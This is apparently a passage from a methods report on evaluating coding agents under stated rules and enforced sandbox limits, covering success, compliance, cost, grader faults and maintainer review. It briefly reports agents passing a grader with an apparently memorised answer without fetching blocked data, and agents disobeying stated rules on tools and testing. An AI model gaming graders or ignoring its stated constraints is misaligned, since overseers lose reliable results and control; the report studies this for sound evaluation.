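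Khatri compared three conditions on two agents: no file, the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open as needed. The 288 graded runs covered 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, with three runs of each task per condition. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a file and 55.6% in both of the other conditions. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without a file, 56.9% with the whole file and 52.9% with the topic pages. Khatri puts the differences between conditions below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but warns that there were too few tasks to establish that the conditions are equivalent. These bounds are too wide for a team that would accept a loss of at most 5 points.

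Attempts that narrowly failed suggest why the files made so little difference. In one, the agent wrote an entire optimisation step but introduced a bug. In another, the agent renewed an expired login token after a request failed, when the task was to renew it beforehand. Neither agent was missing information that a general guide to the repository would contain.

A file can still change how an agent works. One repository's file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code started the full suite an average of 2.44 times per run, compared with 3.67 times without it, and the average run was about 23% shorter. Khatri found this pattern only after looking through the results, and it rests on very few tasks. It may help explain why studies disagree about whether such files save time, since a warning about slow tests shortens runs and a demand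 for more testing lengthens them. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with a file finished sooner and produced less output, the opposite of Gloaguen and colleagues' result.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing restrictions separately. They removed one rule at a time from a set of 18 and ran Claude Code on 35 tasks that it solved only some of the time. Success fell by more than 5 points when they removed any one of three rules, all of them prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". It rose by more than 5 points when they removed any one of four others, which all told the agent to do something, such as follow the code style. But 5 points is less than two of the 35 tasks. Only removing the rule against refactoring had a statistically significant effect, a 20-point drop, and with 18 rules tested, one such result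 could be luck.

They also report that files of randomly chosen rules raised success as much as carefully written ones, from 50.0% to 63.8% on 58 tasks. It is doubtful that the rules caused this increase, because in a second experiment on tasks selected in the same way, the same agent solved 60.3% with no rules. All seven rule files in the first experiment did better than the 50.0% baseline, but they shared that baseline, so one unlucky set of runs without rules would have made all seven look good. A restriction could still plausibly raise success, for instance by keeping an agent away from code it might break, so a study should allow for a change in either direction.

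### Success, compliance and both together

A study of a stated constraint should report, for each arm, the share of runs that solved the task, the share that obeyed the constraint, and the share that did both. For example, an agent might attempt 100 tasks in each arm, with the constraint "add a test that catches the bug".

| Outcome | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Solved and obeyed | 30 | 45 |
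| Solved but disobeyed | 30 | 12 |
| Failed but obeyed | 15 | 33 |
| Failed and disobeyed | 25 | 10 |
| **Success rate** | **60%** | **57%** |
| **Compliance rate** | **45%** | **78%** |
| **Success with compliance** | **30%** | **45%** |

The instruction lowers success by 3 points and raises success with compliance by 15. A team that would merge any working fix, and perhaps write the missing test itself, therefore loses three fixes per hundred tasks, while one that sends back every fix without a test gains 15 usable ones. Both teams would also want to know how much time and how many tokens each run used, since writing tests adds to both.

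Readers can't calculate the third rate from the other two. With 57% success and 78% compliance, the share of runs that did both could be as low as 35%, if every run that broke the constraint solved its task, or as high as 57%, if every successful run complied. With several constraints, the team also has to decide in advance which ones a run must meet to count toward the joint rate. Otherwise one trivial rule can push that rate close to zero, as in ANCHOR.

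None of the three rates measures the effect of obeying. In the constrained arm, the agent solved 45 of the 78 tasks on which it obeyed (58%) and 12 of the 22 on which it didn't (55%). These similar rates don't show that obeying is harmless, because the agent may have skipped the test mainly on hard tasks, where it was already struggling. The tasks on which it obeyed would then have been easier, and it might have solved more than 58% of them if it hadn't obeyed. To find out how many tasks the agent can solve when it always obeys, the team has to enforce the constraint.

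## Adding a constraint that the environment enforces

A team enforces a constraint by changing the computer the agent works on instead of the text it reads. If every directory except `export/` is read-only, the agent can't edit files elsewhere, whether or not it knew about the rule. Enforcement works well for limiting what an agent can reach or use, but it can't easily make an agent reproduce a bug before fixing it.

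### How enforcement works

| Method | What changes | What the agent notices |
|---|---|---|
| Network limit | Traffic can go only to listed sites | Downloads from other sites fail |
| Read-only files | The agent can read everything but write only in chosen directories | Edits elsewhere fail |
| Reduced privileges | The agent runs as an ordinary user, not as an administrator | It can't install software for the whole system |
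| Removed tools | The harness stops offering a tool, such as the file editor | The tool is missing |

An enforced limit can block more than the intended rule forbids. In the CSV example, making the project's top directory read-only to protect source code could cause the tests to fail if the test program saves temporary files there. Davidovich and colleagues therefore checked before each run that forbidden operations failed and permitted ones still worked. If a required check failed, they discarded that copy of the environment and started a new one. They also ran setup and grading without the restrictions.

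The agents were not told about the limits, so they discovered a limit only when something failed, whereas an agent under a stated constraint knows about it from the start.

### Twelve agents under a security policy

Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench, open-source software that adds restrictions to an existing benchmark. They tested 12 pairings of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Each pairing attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

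At the control level, the agent ran as an administrator, had open network access and could write anywhere. The middle level changed only its account, to that of an ordinary user. The strictest level reduced its privileges further, made most of the file system read-only and allowed connections only to a fixed list of 205 internet domains and the harness maker's own service. The researchers did not add domains to suit particular tasks.

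The table compares the control level with the strictest one. Cost is the price of attempting every task once. Solvable tasks are the 82 that an agent could still complete under the strictest policy.

| Model | Success, all 89 tasks | Loss, all 89 | Loss, 82 solvable | Cost change, all 89 | Cost change, 82 solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | 7.1 | 2.4 | +167% | +68% |
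| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | 9.7 | 3.2 | +29% | +24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% → 67.8% | 11.2 | 4.0 | +19% | +11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% → 63.3% | 11.6 | 4.1 | +33% | +21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% → 65.2% | 12.3 | 6.1 | +35% | +36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% → 44.2% | 15.4 | 10.9 | +36% | +5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% → 63.3% | 15.7 | 9.7 | +23% | +24% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% → 40.4% | 16.5 | 11.8 | +34% | +25% |
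| Kimi K3 | 72.3% → 54.7% | 17.6 | 12.2 | +47% | +20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% → 55.8% | 17.6 | 13.0 | +31% | +8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | 18.0 | 12.2 | +16% | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | 18.3 | 13.5 | +21% | +20% |

Most of the loss appeared at the middle level. Average success fell from 73.7% to 61.4% when agents lost administrator rights, then to 59.4% under the full policy. Four of the 12 pairings did slightly better at the strictest level than at the middle one, probably by chance. The strictest level adds several limits at once, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of a network limit, and the total loss of 14 points shouldn't be used as an estimate of it.

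Anyone judging by the number of blocked actions would have identified a different cause, the network limit. Under the strictest policy, network refusals made up 90.5% of all recorded blocks, largely because agents repeated their attempts. Runs that met the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked a privilege. Only a third of the runs with complete logs recorded any block.

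The tasks also differ from ordinary repository work. They include building a compiler, training a text classifier and setting up a web server for Git. Many involve installing software, which an agent seldom needs to do when fixing a bug in a project that is already set up. The same policy might therefore do less harm to bug fixing, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### Impossible tasks and harder tasks

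A policy can make a task harder or impossible. To find out which tasks were still possible, Davidovich and colleagues replayed the benchmark's own solution to each task under the strictest policy. These solutions still worked for 50 tasks. For the other 39, the researchers tried to write a new solution that the policy allowed, and succeeded for 32. Six of the remaining seven tasks explicitly require the agent to install or save something in a protected location, and the seventh needs a file from a site that the policy doesn't allow.

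Repository tasks need a slightly different check because a reference patch is only the finished diff, while Terminal-Bench's solutions are sequences of commands. A patch can usually be applied without a network connection, but that doesn't show that an agent could have installed the packages it needed to test its work. A team can have someone solve a sample of tasks in the restricted environment, working from the issue text without seeing the patch.

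Averaged over the 12 pairings, the loss was 14.2 points on all 89 tasks and 8.6 points on the 82 solvable ones. Repairing the graders, as described below, reduces the second figure to 7.4 points, so about half of the 14.2-point loss came from impossible tasks and faulty grading. The solvable tasks are more informative for a team choosing between agents, but an administrator whose staff assign impossible tasks should still count them, because that work will not get done.

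Impossible tasks can also distort the cost results. Those seven tasks accounted for $1.28 of Grok 4.5's $46.20 total at the control level, and $47.85 of its $123.49 total under the strictest policy. Without them, its cost rose 68% instead of 167%, still the largest increase in the group.

Whether a task's original solution still worked under the policy predicted how much the policy would lower success and raise cost. On the 50 tasks where it still worked, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance, and the average cost multiplier was 1.14. On the 32 that needed a new solution, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the multiplier was 2.59. A team can replay the original solutions before paying for any agent runs. If the constraint breaks none of them, the team may need different tasks to detect an effect.

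### Graders that stop working under a constraint

One task asks the agent to build SQLite, a small database program, and make it available to run. Under the strictest policy, all 36 runs failed. Many agents had built the program correctly in their own workspace, but the grader checked only where an administrator would normally install it. When Davidovich and colleagues changed the grader to accept the workspace copy too, 80.6% of the runs passed, compared with 97.2% at the control level. The policy therefore lowered the pass rate on this task by about 17 points, rather than the 97 points measured with the original grader.

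They repaired five graders in this way. Each repaired grader looked for the agent's work in one more place, at every policy level. The task's instructions and the substantive checks stayed the same. Only one other task improved, from 0% to 19.4%. On a third task, agents still failed because they had computed the right answers but installed the software where only their own scripts could find it.

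These graders had already gone through one round of repairs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version, and fixing them raised some agents' scores by up to 12 points. A grader that works well in an open environment can still reject correct work done under a constraint, so the team should test it on solutions produced under that constraint.

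A grader can also pass a run that should have failed. The task that needs a file from a blocked site asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, and the grader checks only whether the answer contains the expected number. Thirteen runs passed by submitting that number. In the one case whose log Davidovich and colleagues describe, the agent had never obtained the data. They suspect that the model had memorised the answer, although the log can't prove it. Passes like these make a constraint look less harmful than it is. A review of failed runs won't find them, so the team should also read some successful runs on tasks it believes are impossible.

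### Cost as an outcome

A constraint can have a large effect that doesn't show up in success rates. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times at each level of constraint on each of two tasks. On one, success stayed at about 84% under the strictest policy, but the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the other, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. Nearly all the extra cost came from agents that built software from source or looked for substitute data when the usual installation or download failed.

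The time limit determines how much of this extra effort turns into failure. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that failed by running out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Agents rarely gave up early at any level. With more time, some of the runs that hit the limit might have succeeded at a higher cost. The current version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely reach that limit. Repeating the experiment there might show a smaller drop in success and a larger rise in cost.

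Costs also depend on the pairing of model and harness. Davidovich and colleagues tested two models in each other's harnesses on all 89 tasks:

| Model and harness | Success, control → strictest | Cost, control → strictest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 (+16%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build | 34.5% → 25.5% | $12.85 → $10.26 (−20%) |
| Grok 4.5 in Codex | 76.8% → 62.9% | $61.69 → $122.32 (+98%) |
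| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 (+167%) |

Grok 4.5 became much more expensive in both harnesses, which suggests that the model is part of the reason. Luna's cost rose in one harness and fell in the other. The lower cost isn't much of a saving, because Luna solved only a quarter of the tasks in that harness.

Dividing the total cost, including failed runs, by the number of tasks solved gives a cost per solved task, which is one way to combine the two outcomes. For Luna in Codex, this figure rises 55%, from about $0.21 to $0.32, although total spending rises only 16%. For Grok 4.5 in its own harness, it rises from $0.63 to $1.85. A team should report this figure alongside the success rate, because a constraint that stops agents early can make each solved task cheaper while leaving many more unsolved.

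### Removing tools

Losing a tool may matter little if another tool can do the same job. Yang, Yu and Desell tested Claude Code and Codex with three sets of tools: the full default set, a shell with file reading and search but no editing tools, and a single tool for running code. The agents attempted 93 computation tasks as well as the 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench. The table compares the single tool with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell set for computation and the full set for bug fixes.

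| Tasks and agent | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% |
| Computation, Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (may be chance) |
| Bug fixes, Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (may be chance) |
| Bug fixes, Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% |

Success changed by less than three points in every comparison, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The agents could still read, edit and run code, but had to do it differently. On bug fixes, Claude Code had to write a script for each edit and produced 39.9% more output tokens. Codex combined several lookups in one script and kept the results short, which saved input tokens. Taking away fewer tools was not always cheaper, since the shell set was the most expensive of the three for Codex on bug fixes.

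Claude Code's restriction was enforced, but Codex had no switch for removing its editing tool, so Yang, Yu and Desell told it in the prompt not to use the tool. In this report's terms, Codex had a stated constraint. Codex seems to have mostly complied. In an audit of 110 logs from its bug fixes, they counted 344 uses of the editing tool with the full set, 7 with the shell set and 4 with the single tool. The audit would not detect edits made in other ways, so the Codex savings depend on an instruction it could have ignored.

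In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restricted agents' ability to run tests. They gave three agents 200 SWE-bench tasks. In the most restricted condition, they told the agents not to run tests and left out the software that the projects depend on. For Claude Code and Codex, success rates averaged only 1.25 percentage points lower than with unlimited testing. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens, and Codex used 1% to 14% fewer.

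They also directly compared an instruction with enforcement. On 100 tasks, Claude Code solved 67 with unlimited testing, 64 when told not to test, and 63 when the harness blocked the test commands. When told not to test, it still tried to run tests an average of 0.76 times per task. Those attempts don't seem to have helped much, but with one run per task, a difference of one task is weak evidence either way.

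The models may have memorised some of these public fixes, so it would be risky to conclude from this that agents don't need tests. Lin and colleagues note that patches from the two arms were rarely identical, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. But a model can have memorised the idea behind a fix and still write it differently each time.

### Telling the agent about an enforced limit

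A team that enforces a limit can also tell the agent about it, which might prevent some wasted attempts. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement and announcement separately in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* They capped tokens at roughly the number needed for two attempts at a fix. A small open model tried to repair 136 short Python functions, four times in each condition.

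| What the prompt contained | Success without the cap | Success with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| An unrelated sentence | not tested | 60.7% |
| The size of the cap | 76.5% | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap lowered success by 20 points. With the cap enforced, announcing it raised success by 4.4 points, but a sentence saying only that the task was one of a batch (the middle row) raised success by 7.2 points (95% interval 4.0 to 10.5). Compared with that sentence, announcing the cap changed success by −2.8 points (−6.2 to +0.7), so the benefit apparently came from adding a sentence, regardless of its content.

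One sentence may matter less to a stronger agent with a long prompt. Even so, a team that announces a constraint in one arm should consider adding a neutral sentence of similar length to the other. The experiment also shows that the number of tokens used per solved task can mislead when considered alone. The cap reduced it from 13,720 to 1,179, but the model also solved 20 fewer tasks in every hundred.

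### Keeping the arms alike

Both arms need the same model version, harness version, task prompt, time limit and hardware. Specifying the same model does not always ensure that it answers every request. In the security experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests meant for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's safety system redirected them. A team should record which model answered each request and compare each model's share between arms.

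Hardware can change results by as much as an added constraint does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one model and one harness. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited memory and processing power than with strict limits. Without the limits, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and agents could also try approaches that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points.

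Identical limits can still affect the arms differently. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared more and less detailed task descriptions, at first with a limit of 60 turns per run. Agents with sparse descriptions needed more turns, so the limit cut off more of their runs. When the researchers doubled the limit and repeated the 112 runs that had reached it, 108 succeeded. A constraint that makes agents take longer will cause the same problem. To see what the agent can do under the constraint, the team can set limits so high that neither arm reaches them. If it wants to know what users would get, it can keep the limits it uses in daily work and report how many runs reached them in each arm.

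The team should also run the two arms over the same period. Anthropic has noticed that success varies with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, though it has not measured the effect. If all the unconstrained runs happen on Sunday and all the constrained ones on Monday, a slowdown on one day could look like an effect of the constraint. Lin and colleagues avoided this by running every arm of a task at the same time on identical machines. With fewer machines, a team can alternate the arms within each task and randomise which goes first.

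The team needs a written rule, before it starts, for repeating runs that fail because a server crashes or the model's service goes down. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, reran every run interrupted this way under the same settings, and applied the same rule in every condition. Davidovich and colleagues did the same, and never repeated a run that already had a score. If scored runs could be repeated, a team could keep retrying disappointing runs in one condition until they passed.

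Out-of-memory failures are harder to classify. If a constraint leads an agent to build a large program from source and the build runs out of memory, the failure may be an effect of the constraint, and repeating the run until it finishes would hide that effect. A sensible rule is to give both arms ample memory, count any remaining out-of-memory failures as results, and repeat only runs that failed for reasons outside the agent's control. The team should report the number of repeats in each arm, since a large difference suggests that the constraint is causing some of the failures that led to repeats.

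Vendors charge less for text that their servers have recently processed, so a run can cost less just because a similar one came right before it. Yang, Yu and Desell found no documented way to turn this caching off and adjusted their costs for the shared opening part of the prompt. Interleaving runs from the different arms helps here too, and reporting token counts lets readers recalculate the cost at other prices.

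### Comparing enforced and stated constraints

Zhu and colleagues found an average gain of 0.7 points in completion with the stated constraints in ANCHOR, while every pairing in the security experiment, where the environment enforced the limits, lost at least 7.1 points. Any of several other differences between the experiments could account for much of this gap. ANCHOR's agents fixed problems in repositories and often disobeyed rules about testing, workflow and reporting. The agents in the security experiment did command-line jobs, many of which depended on permissions that the policy removed, and nobody had told them about the limits. The models and harnesses also differed.

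The experiments on tools and tests suggest that the ability a constraint removes may matter more than how a team applies the constraint. Enforcement did little harm to success when agents could do the same work another way or solve the tasks without the missing ability. The direct comparison by Lin and colleagues also suggests this, but it covers only one agent, one rule and 100 tasks.

A team can run its own comparison with three arms, using the CSV bug and similar tasks. In the first arm, the agent gets no rule. In the second, the team tells it to edit only files in `export/` and `tests/export/`. In the third, the team gives the same instruction and makes all other source files read-only. The difference between the first two arms is the effect of stating the rule. If the agent solves fewer tasks in the third arm than in the second, some of its successes in the second arm probably depended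 on breaking the rule.

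## Deciding whether a change succeeded

In most of the experiments described so far, a run succeeded if it passed a set of tests. A maintainer might still reject a change that passes. In the CSV example, an agent could restore the missing row and pass every hidden test, but also unnecessarily rewrite half the export module. Limiting the size of changes might not help the agent pass more tests, but it could make the maintainer much more likely to merge the change. The result of a study can therefore depend on how the team defines success.

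### Five standards, from cheapest to most expensive

| Standard | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Computer time | Poor design, unrelated edits and any bug without a test |
| Automated quality checks | Writing the checks for each project or task | Problems that nobody thought to check for |
| Review by a maintainer | An expert's time for every patch | Bugs the maintainer overlooks |
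| An actual merge | Review and revision in a live project | Bad changes that maintainers merged without a close look |
| Later history of the code | Months of waiting | Changes that nobody merged, and bugs that nobody has found yet |

Hidden tests let a team grade far more runs than people could review. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* compares seven agents on 65 of the company's merged pull requests, with three attempts per agent on each, for a total of 1,365 runs. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once. But even when the tests are sound, these results can't show how many of the changes Snowflake's engineers would have merged.

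A merge is limited evidence that a change succeeded, because maintainers often merge agents' changes within minutes, as Russo found. A paired study also produces two patches for every task, and a project can merge only one of them. The code's later history covers only merged changes, so it has the same problem. If a constraint makes an agent fail the hardest tasks, the merged changes will come from easier tasks and may need fewer fixes later, even though the agent did worse overall.

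### METR's maintainer study

METR (2026) measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 agent patches. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one was from Sphinx, which builds documentation; and one was from pytest, a testing tool. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

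METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each issue. It asked the maintainers to review each patch as they would any other pull request, and didn't tell them whether a person or an agent had written it. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

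The main analysis counts any patch that failed the hidden tests as one the maintainer would reject. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. With a sample this small, the true share of such issues could be as high as 19%, and later audits found many overly strict tests in this benchmark. A team using this method should send its reviewers a random sample of failed patches from both arms, because a constraint could change how often valid patches fail the tests.

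### The human-patch baseline

Reviewers can be stricter or more lenient than the people who originally merged a change. To allow for this, METR also gave its maintainers 47 of the human-written reference patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

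METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = share of agent patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and 68% of human patches, the model's adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. This treats the human rate as the highest anyone could expect from these reviewers. It also assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject a good agent patch as a good human one.

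METR's error intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline comes from only 47 patches, so the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. Dividing the same 34% by rates in that range gives adjusted rates from 43% to 62%.

### What the maintainers rejected

After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, so a figure from one project may not apply to another.

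Maintainers rejected passing patches mainly because they didn't properly fix the reported problem, broke other code, or were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't fix the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. A style rule might therefore help one model much more than another.

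METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, but METR is confident that the time horizon based on the tests is much longer.

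The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference in yearly growth fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be chance. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

METR lists several limits. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had only one attempt, so the results don't show that agents can't satisfy a maintainer. The reviewers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The study used one harness and part of one benchmark, and its newest models date from late 2025. Current agents are much stronger, so the method is now more useful than the 24.2-point figure.

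METR asked maintainers not to hold missing tests against a patch, because nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. In a study of a constraint such as "add a test with every fix", copying this instruction would hide much of the constraint's benefit.

### FrontierCode and maintainers' written criteria

It takes less work to have maintainers write down their criteria once and then apply those criteria automatically to every patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company that makes Devin, built this way. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for repositories they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

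Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. Others, such as readability, affect the score but don't prevent a pass. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it satisfies.

FrontierCode supplements hidden tests with the project's own build and style checks, limits on which files and how many lines a patch may change, and a language model's judgment of code quality. It also checks that the agent's new tests fail on the old code, although a broken test would fail there too. If the agent's function names or error messages differ from those in the hidden tests, a language model can adapt the tests to match.

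These criteria can catch problems that a test of the output would miss. In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. A blocker rejects this solution because, if a maintainer later changed where the function sends warnings, the program would split each of these warnings between two places.

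Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, keeps the method but draws on 55% more repositories and uses 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even if the prompt mentions only one place. These are some of the scores, each at the model's best effort setting:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
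| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Cognition's own model fell from third to sixth among the eight models in the full comparison. The new version changed both the tasks and the grading, so the stricter criteria may not be the only cause of the drop.

In November, Anthropic published a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable ran at a very high effort setting and Carbon at a medium one, so the comparison isn't equal. More effort doesn't always help. Fable scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

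The score depends on both the share of patches that clear every blocker and the average points those patches earn, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the patches. If 60% of patches cleared every blocker, and those patches earned 82% of the available points on average, the score would be about 49%. In a constraint study, the share of patches that clear every blocker is easier to interpret than the score, because a change in the score could come from either part.

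No maintainer reviews each new patch, so the reliability of FrontierCode's results depends on its criteria. Lu and colleagues report that its false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, meaning that it passes fewer wrong solutions. SWE-Bench Pro is a weak standard for comparison, though, because OpenAI later found many broken tasks in it. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination, so most outside teams can copy the method but can't use the benchmark.

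They can also copy its quality control. Each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference patch and checks that it passes. In a constraint study, the author should write that alternative solution under the constraint.

### How the standard can reverse the result

Suppose a team tests the rule "change at most 40 lines outside the tests" on 100 tasks. Without the rule, the agent often tidies up code that has nothing to do with the bug. With it, the agent sometimes leaves out a necessary part of a larger fix. These invented results show what could happen:

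| Outcome | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the hidden tests | 30 | 36 |
| Passes, but the maintainer rejects unrelated changes | 22 | 6 |
| Passes, but the maintainer rejects it for another reason | 13 | 16 |
| Passes, and the maintainer would merge it | 35 | 42 |
| **Passes the hidden tests** | **70%** | **64%** |
| **Maintainer would merge** | **35%** | **42%** |

The limit lowers the success rate by 6 points when success is judged by the tests, but raises it by 7 points when the maintainer judges. If chance played no part in these differences, a team with a non-inferiority margin of 5 points would reject the limit based on the test results and adopt it based on the maintainer's reviews.

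The reversal can also go the other way. Suppose the same mistake that drops a row from CSV files also affects another export format, but the issue mentions only CSV. An agent allowed to make a larger change might fix both, while one under a tight limit might fix only CSV. If the hidden tests cover only CSV, both patches pass, but a maintainer who knows about the other format would accept only the broader one.

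Automated criteria can also overlap with the constraint being tested. If a FrontierCode-style grader fails every patch over 40 lines, and the constraint is a 40-line limit, the constrained arm will have more successes just because it stays under the limit. The team should remove that criterion from its measure of success and report it as compliance.

### Hiding the arm from reviewers

A maintainer who likes small changes may judge a patch more generously after learning that the agent worked under a size limit. Blinding, which means hiding from maintainers which arm of the study a patch came from, reduces this bias. Blinding is harder when the constraint leaves visible marks, such as very short diffs or a comment above every new function. METR had a similar problem, because maintainers could sometimes have recognised the style of AI-written code or remembered a human patch that their project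 had merged.

A team can remove text that reveals the constraint but isn't part of the work, such as a line in the pull request description that says "I kept this under 40 lines as instructed". It shouldn't remove the extra tests or comments that a constraint produced, because maintainers would see those in real use and their reaction is part of the effect. It can still avoid telling reviewers which constraint it is studying, and mix in human patches so that a short diff doesn't reveal which experimental group it came from.

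After the reviews, the team can ask each maintainer to guess which arm each patch came from. If half the patches come from each arm and 80% of the guesses are right, the blinding has largely failed. To find out whether that matters, the team can give a separate group of reviewers a random sample of patches, with the arm shown on half of them. If showing the arm changes either arm's acceptance rate, the reviewers' opinion of the constraint is probably affecting the main results too.

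Having the same maintainer review both versions of a task helps, because a strict reviewer will then affect both arms. But the first version may influence the verdict on the second. METR divided its reviews into waves in which each issue appeared at most once, and found no sign that verdicts became harsher or more lenient in later waves. It estimated a rise of 1.6 points per wave, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +9, so a moderate effect remains possible. A team should randomise which arm comes first.

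### Agreement between reviewers

METR's study can't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch, because Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each and the two scikit-learn maintainers split that project's patches between them. A study of added constraints should have at least two maintainers review some of the same patches independently.

Suppose two maintainers review 100 patches. Both accept 40, both reject 35, and they disagree about 25, so they agree on 75%. One accepts 55 in total and the other accepts 50. Two people accepting patches at random at those rates would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could be:

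(75% − 50%) ÷ (100% − 50%) = 0.5

This is much lower than the 0.83 that Zhu and colleagues' engineers reached on specific requirements. The difference is plausible because a merge decision involves more personal judgment.

Random errors in verdicts make a constraint look less harmful than it is. Suppose careful review would accept 60% of patches without a constraint and 50% with it, but 15% of both acceptances and rejections in each arm are recorded wrongly. The measured acceptance rates will be about 57% and 50%. The measured loss is then 7 points instead of 10, which could put it within a margin of 8 points. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the 3-point understatement.

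Having more reviewers per patch can reduce this error. For example, a third maintainer can decide when two disagree. It also helps if reviewers agree beforehand on what counts as a blocker and practise on a few patches from outside the study. The team should report reviewer agreement separately for each arm, because a constraint that produces unusual patches may make reviewers less consistent.

### Fixing the main outcome in advance

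Reasonable choices in the analysis can change a result considerably. The human-patch adjustment alone reduces METR's average gap between test results and maintainers' decisions by more than 10 points, and including only the leading models lowers the adjusted gap further, to 20.6 points. METR reports all of these versions, but a team that wants a constraint to look harmless could publish only the most favorable one.

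The team should choose one main outcome before the first run. For a rule that affects how code is written, a good choice is the share of runs that produce a patch that passes the hidden tests and that a maintainer would merge unchanged. For a network block on routine bug fixes, hidden tests may be enough, with maintainers reviewing a sample for unexpected loss of quality. The team should still report its results on the other standards it measured, including any that conflict with the main outcome.

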